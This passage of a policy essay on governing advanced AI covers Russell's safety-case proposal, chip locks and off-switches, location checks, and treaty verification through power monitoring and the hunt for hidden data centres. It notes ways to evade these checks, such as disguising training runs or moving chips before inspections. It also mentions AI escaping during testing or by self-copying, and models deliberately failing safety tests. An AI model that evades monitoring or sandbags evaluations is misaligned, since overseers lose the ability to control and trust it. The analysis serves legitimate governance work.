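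The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text supports the second reading better. It uses the word "prohibition" and sets a condition that no developer can meet alone, because the public might not want a system even if its developer proved it safe. Russell is right that the prohibition is conditional, but the statement does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus or how to measure public support.

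The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. A majority, 64 per cent, thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated situation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided.

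The more important difference is that the statement covers development, while Russell's Senate proposal covers release. A check before release suits a medicine, which does nothing in a warehouse. But if an AI system escaped during testing, this check would come too late, as would the voluntary one in Trump's June order, so a regulator would have to approve the training itself.

### Locks in the chips

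Software costs nothing to copy, and anyone can publish it anonymously, so Russell wants part of the enforcement built into hardware. The most advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars. He has proposed chips that check a program's credentials before running it, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate.

One kind of credential is a regulator's permission to run a particular model. The regulator examines the model, computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The chip contains a matching public key and runs the model only if the signature is valid. Changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint, so a user who removed the safeguards would also lose the permission.

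The other kind is a mathematical proof that the software has some property. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and the chip can do it without relying on whoever wrote the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee showed in 1996 that this works for small programs that filter network traffic. Russell likes the approach because it needs no central authority to hand out permits. However, somebody would still have to decide what the proofs must show, which would give them considerable power.

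Only permission could work soon for a large language model. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and engineers can prove simple things about it, such as that it stays within its own memory. But the model's output depends on billions or trillions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to state "does not help terrorists" as a mathematical property of those numbers, let alone prove it.

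In November 2026 Russell applied the idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises his interview with ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. He warned that users could strip the safeguards from such models and use them to make biological weapons, perhaps within a year, and suggested manufacturing chips with a lock that nobody could remove. He also wanted a cryptographic shutdown code for AI agents that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The chip lock avoids a weakness in his 2023 call for open-source systems to carry their own termination code, which anyone able to remove a model's safeguards could also remove.

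The lock would arrive too late for the danger he described. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chips able to enforce rules would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That makes five and a half to eight years, and the chips already in use would keep running whatever their owners liked. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, including these:

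| Mechanism | How it works | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Meters reveal large, steady loads | Usable now for rough detection |
| Location checks by software | Trusted servers time a chip's replies | Near-term |
| Operation counting | A secure circuit on the chip counts its calculations | Needs research |
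| Off-switches | The chip stops unless somebody renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint control | Several governments must sign before a large training run starts | Speculative |

The designs for off-switches are fairly detailed. One scatters 10,000 security circuits across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks part of the chip until a new licence arrives. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can be set to destroy the chip. Neither design has been shown to withstand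 a determined government that physically holds the hardware, but Ansari argues that it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find.

Location checks are much closer to becoming law. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s. The technique is one option in the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling chips to China that a House committee approved in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

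The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

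Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would show only where a chip is, not what the chip is doing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the bill lets officials choose "periodic" inspections instead of location checks, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time.

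### How countries could check on each other

If the United States and China agreed to pause the training of more capable models, verifying the agreement would involve three tasks, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026): tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count nearly every chip as it was made. If counting failed, governments could halt production.

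In a known data centre, inspectors still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Uranium for a bomb is physically different from uranium for a power station, but no physical trace distinguishes forbidden computing from permitted computing. Inspectors would need to measure the chips while they run, or have the chips repeat their computations.

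Measuring a data centre's power use is a promising way to detect hidden AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that can detect this rhythm when an operator claims only to be serving customers. It detects most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more computing, so a month of training would take almost two. The meter may be less able to detect training by reward, which spends much of its computing on generating answers and could look more like ordinary use.

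Inspectors could also ask the operator to save snapshots of its work. They could then repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match, and they wouldn't have to repeat much. If an operator misused 1 per cent of its chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misused chip, however large the data centre was.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one fails. Some layers rely on the chips themselves, some on equipment outside them, and some on people, including whistleblowers. Where these methods are not good enough, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use a cruder one, requiring the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

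Hidden data centres are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s because it needs distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 has cooling like a hospital's and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

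How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits if each H100 performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100s at the hidden site | 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | 10<sup>27</sup> calculations |
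|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site small enough to escape the satellites is no threat under the loosest limit, but under the strictest, the one in the draft treaty, a shipping container of computers could exceed the limit within a year. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time, which would make verification harder. They are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Ansari cites one project whose computers needed to synchronise only every 38 minutes, and start-ups that have trained models across continents, though these had at most 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

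*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. It also warns that very capable AI might defeat the verification equipment, which is an argument for agreeing on a pause before such systems exist. A pause of a year or two would be much easier to verify than a permanent one, because hidden sites would have less time to train models and researchers would have less time to reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

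### Objections

The most common objection is that Russell's rule amounts to a ban, because no developer can prove such a low risk for a large model. Russell largely accepts this. In the IASEAI session he said that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it cannot support the guarantees people need. But the rule need not ban every large model. A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is much easier to show than that a powerful model would choose not to cause one. This argument would stop working as models improved, and it depends on tests that some models may deliberately fail. For superintelligence, the rule would be a ban until somebody found a way to build it that allowed a proof, and it would be more honest for Russell to say so.

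Critics also fear that strict rules would protect the largest companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but argues that they must not become an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. If a safety case cost $50 million, it would take 10 per cent of a company's annual revenue of $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent of $50 billion. A government can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to the most expensive training runs, which small companies can't afford. The chip lock is harder to defend against this criticism because it would restrict the open-weight models that small companies and poorer countries depend on. Whoever controlled the keys could also abuse them.

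Countries outside an agreement could also keep developing AI by themselves. Russell replies that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and that governments have cooperated on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. An agreement would also have some force against outsiders for now, because there are few chip suppliers and outsiders would struggle to obtain enough hardware. But Ansari cites research that found very strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own chips. Many governments would also refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Requiring a majority of several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure them, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

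Finally, a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI. Russell told the German newspaper that many of these do not require AGI, and gave the example of the models that predict the shapes of proteins, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. This is a good reply for benefits that specialised systems can deliver, but it is less convincing for research that draws on many fields at once, where a general system might find something that no specialised one would. A government that adopted Russell's plan should admit that waiting would harm the people those discoveries would have helped.

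### Incident reports and machines without goals

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, made a less ambitious proposal in New Delhi. He said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most critical piece of safety infrastructure. Digital Watch reports that 25 organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks, under a code of conduct that began with the G7's Hiroshima process. Cormann wanted companies to share their failures and near misses too, and thought this could grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories.

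Governments could start collecting incident reports immediately, since this requires neither new chips nor proof that any model is safe. The reports would also give regulators some of the failure records they lack for AI. But reports help only after something has gone wrong, and they cannot prevent a disaster that nobody survives. Companies would not face legal penalties for reporting to Cormann's centre in good faith, which could conflict with Russell's wish to hold them liable. US aviation regulators handle a similar conflict by waiving some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes, unless there was an accident. AI regulators could likewise protect a company that reports a near miss while leaving it liable for actual harm.

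Yoshua Bengio's project LawZero is developing AI systems that have no goals and take no actions, but only estimate how likely statements are to be true, The Manila Times reports. Without goals, such a system would have no reason to resist being switched off. It would also leave decisions about how to act to people, unlike the machine in Russell's assistance game, which acts on people's behalf while remaining unsure what they want.

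But a good predictor can easily become part of an agent. A user could ask which action would most probably achieve some aim, have a simple program carry it out, and repeat. So governments would still need rules about what people may connect to such a system. Bengio also admitted that the big companies are not prioritizing this work, because the market rewards quick results. Russell's approval rule could change that. If a company could not sell a powerful agent without a convincing safety case, it would have a commercial reason to invest in designs that make such a case possible.
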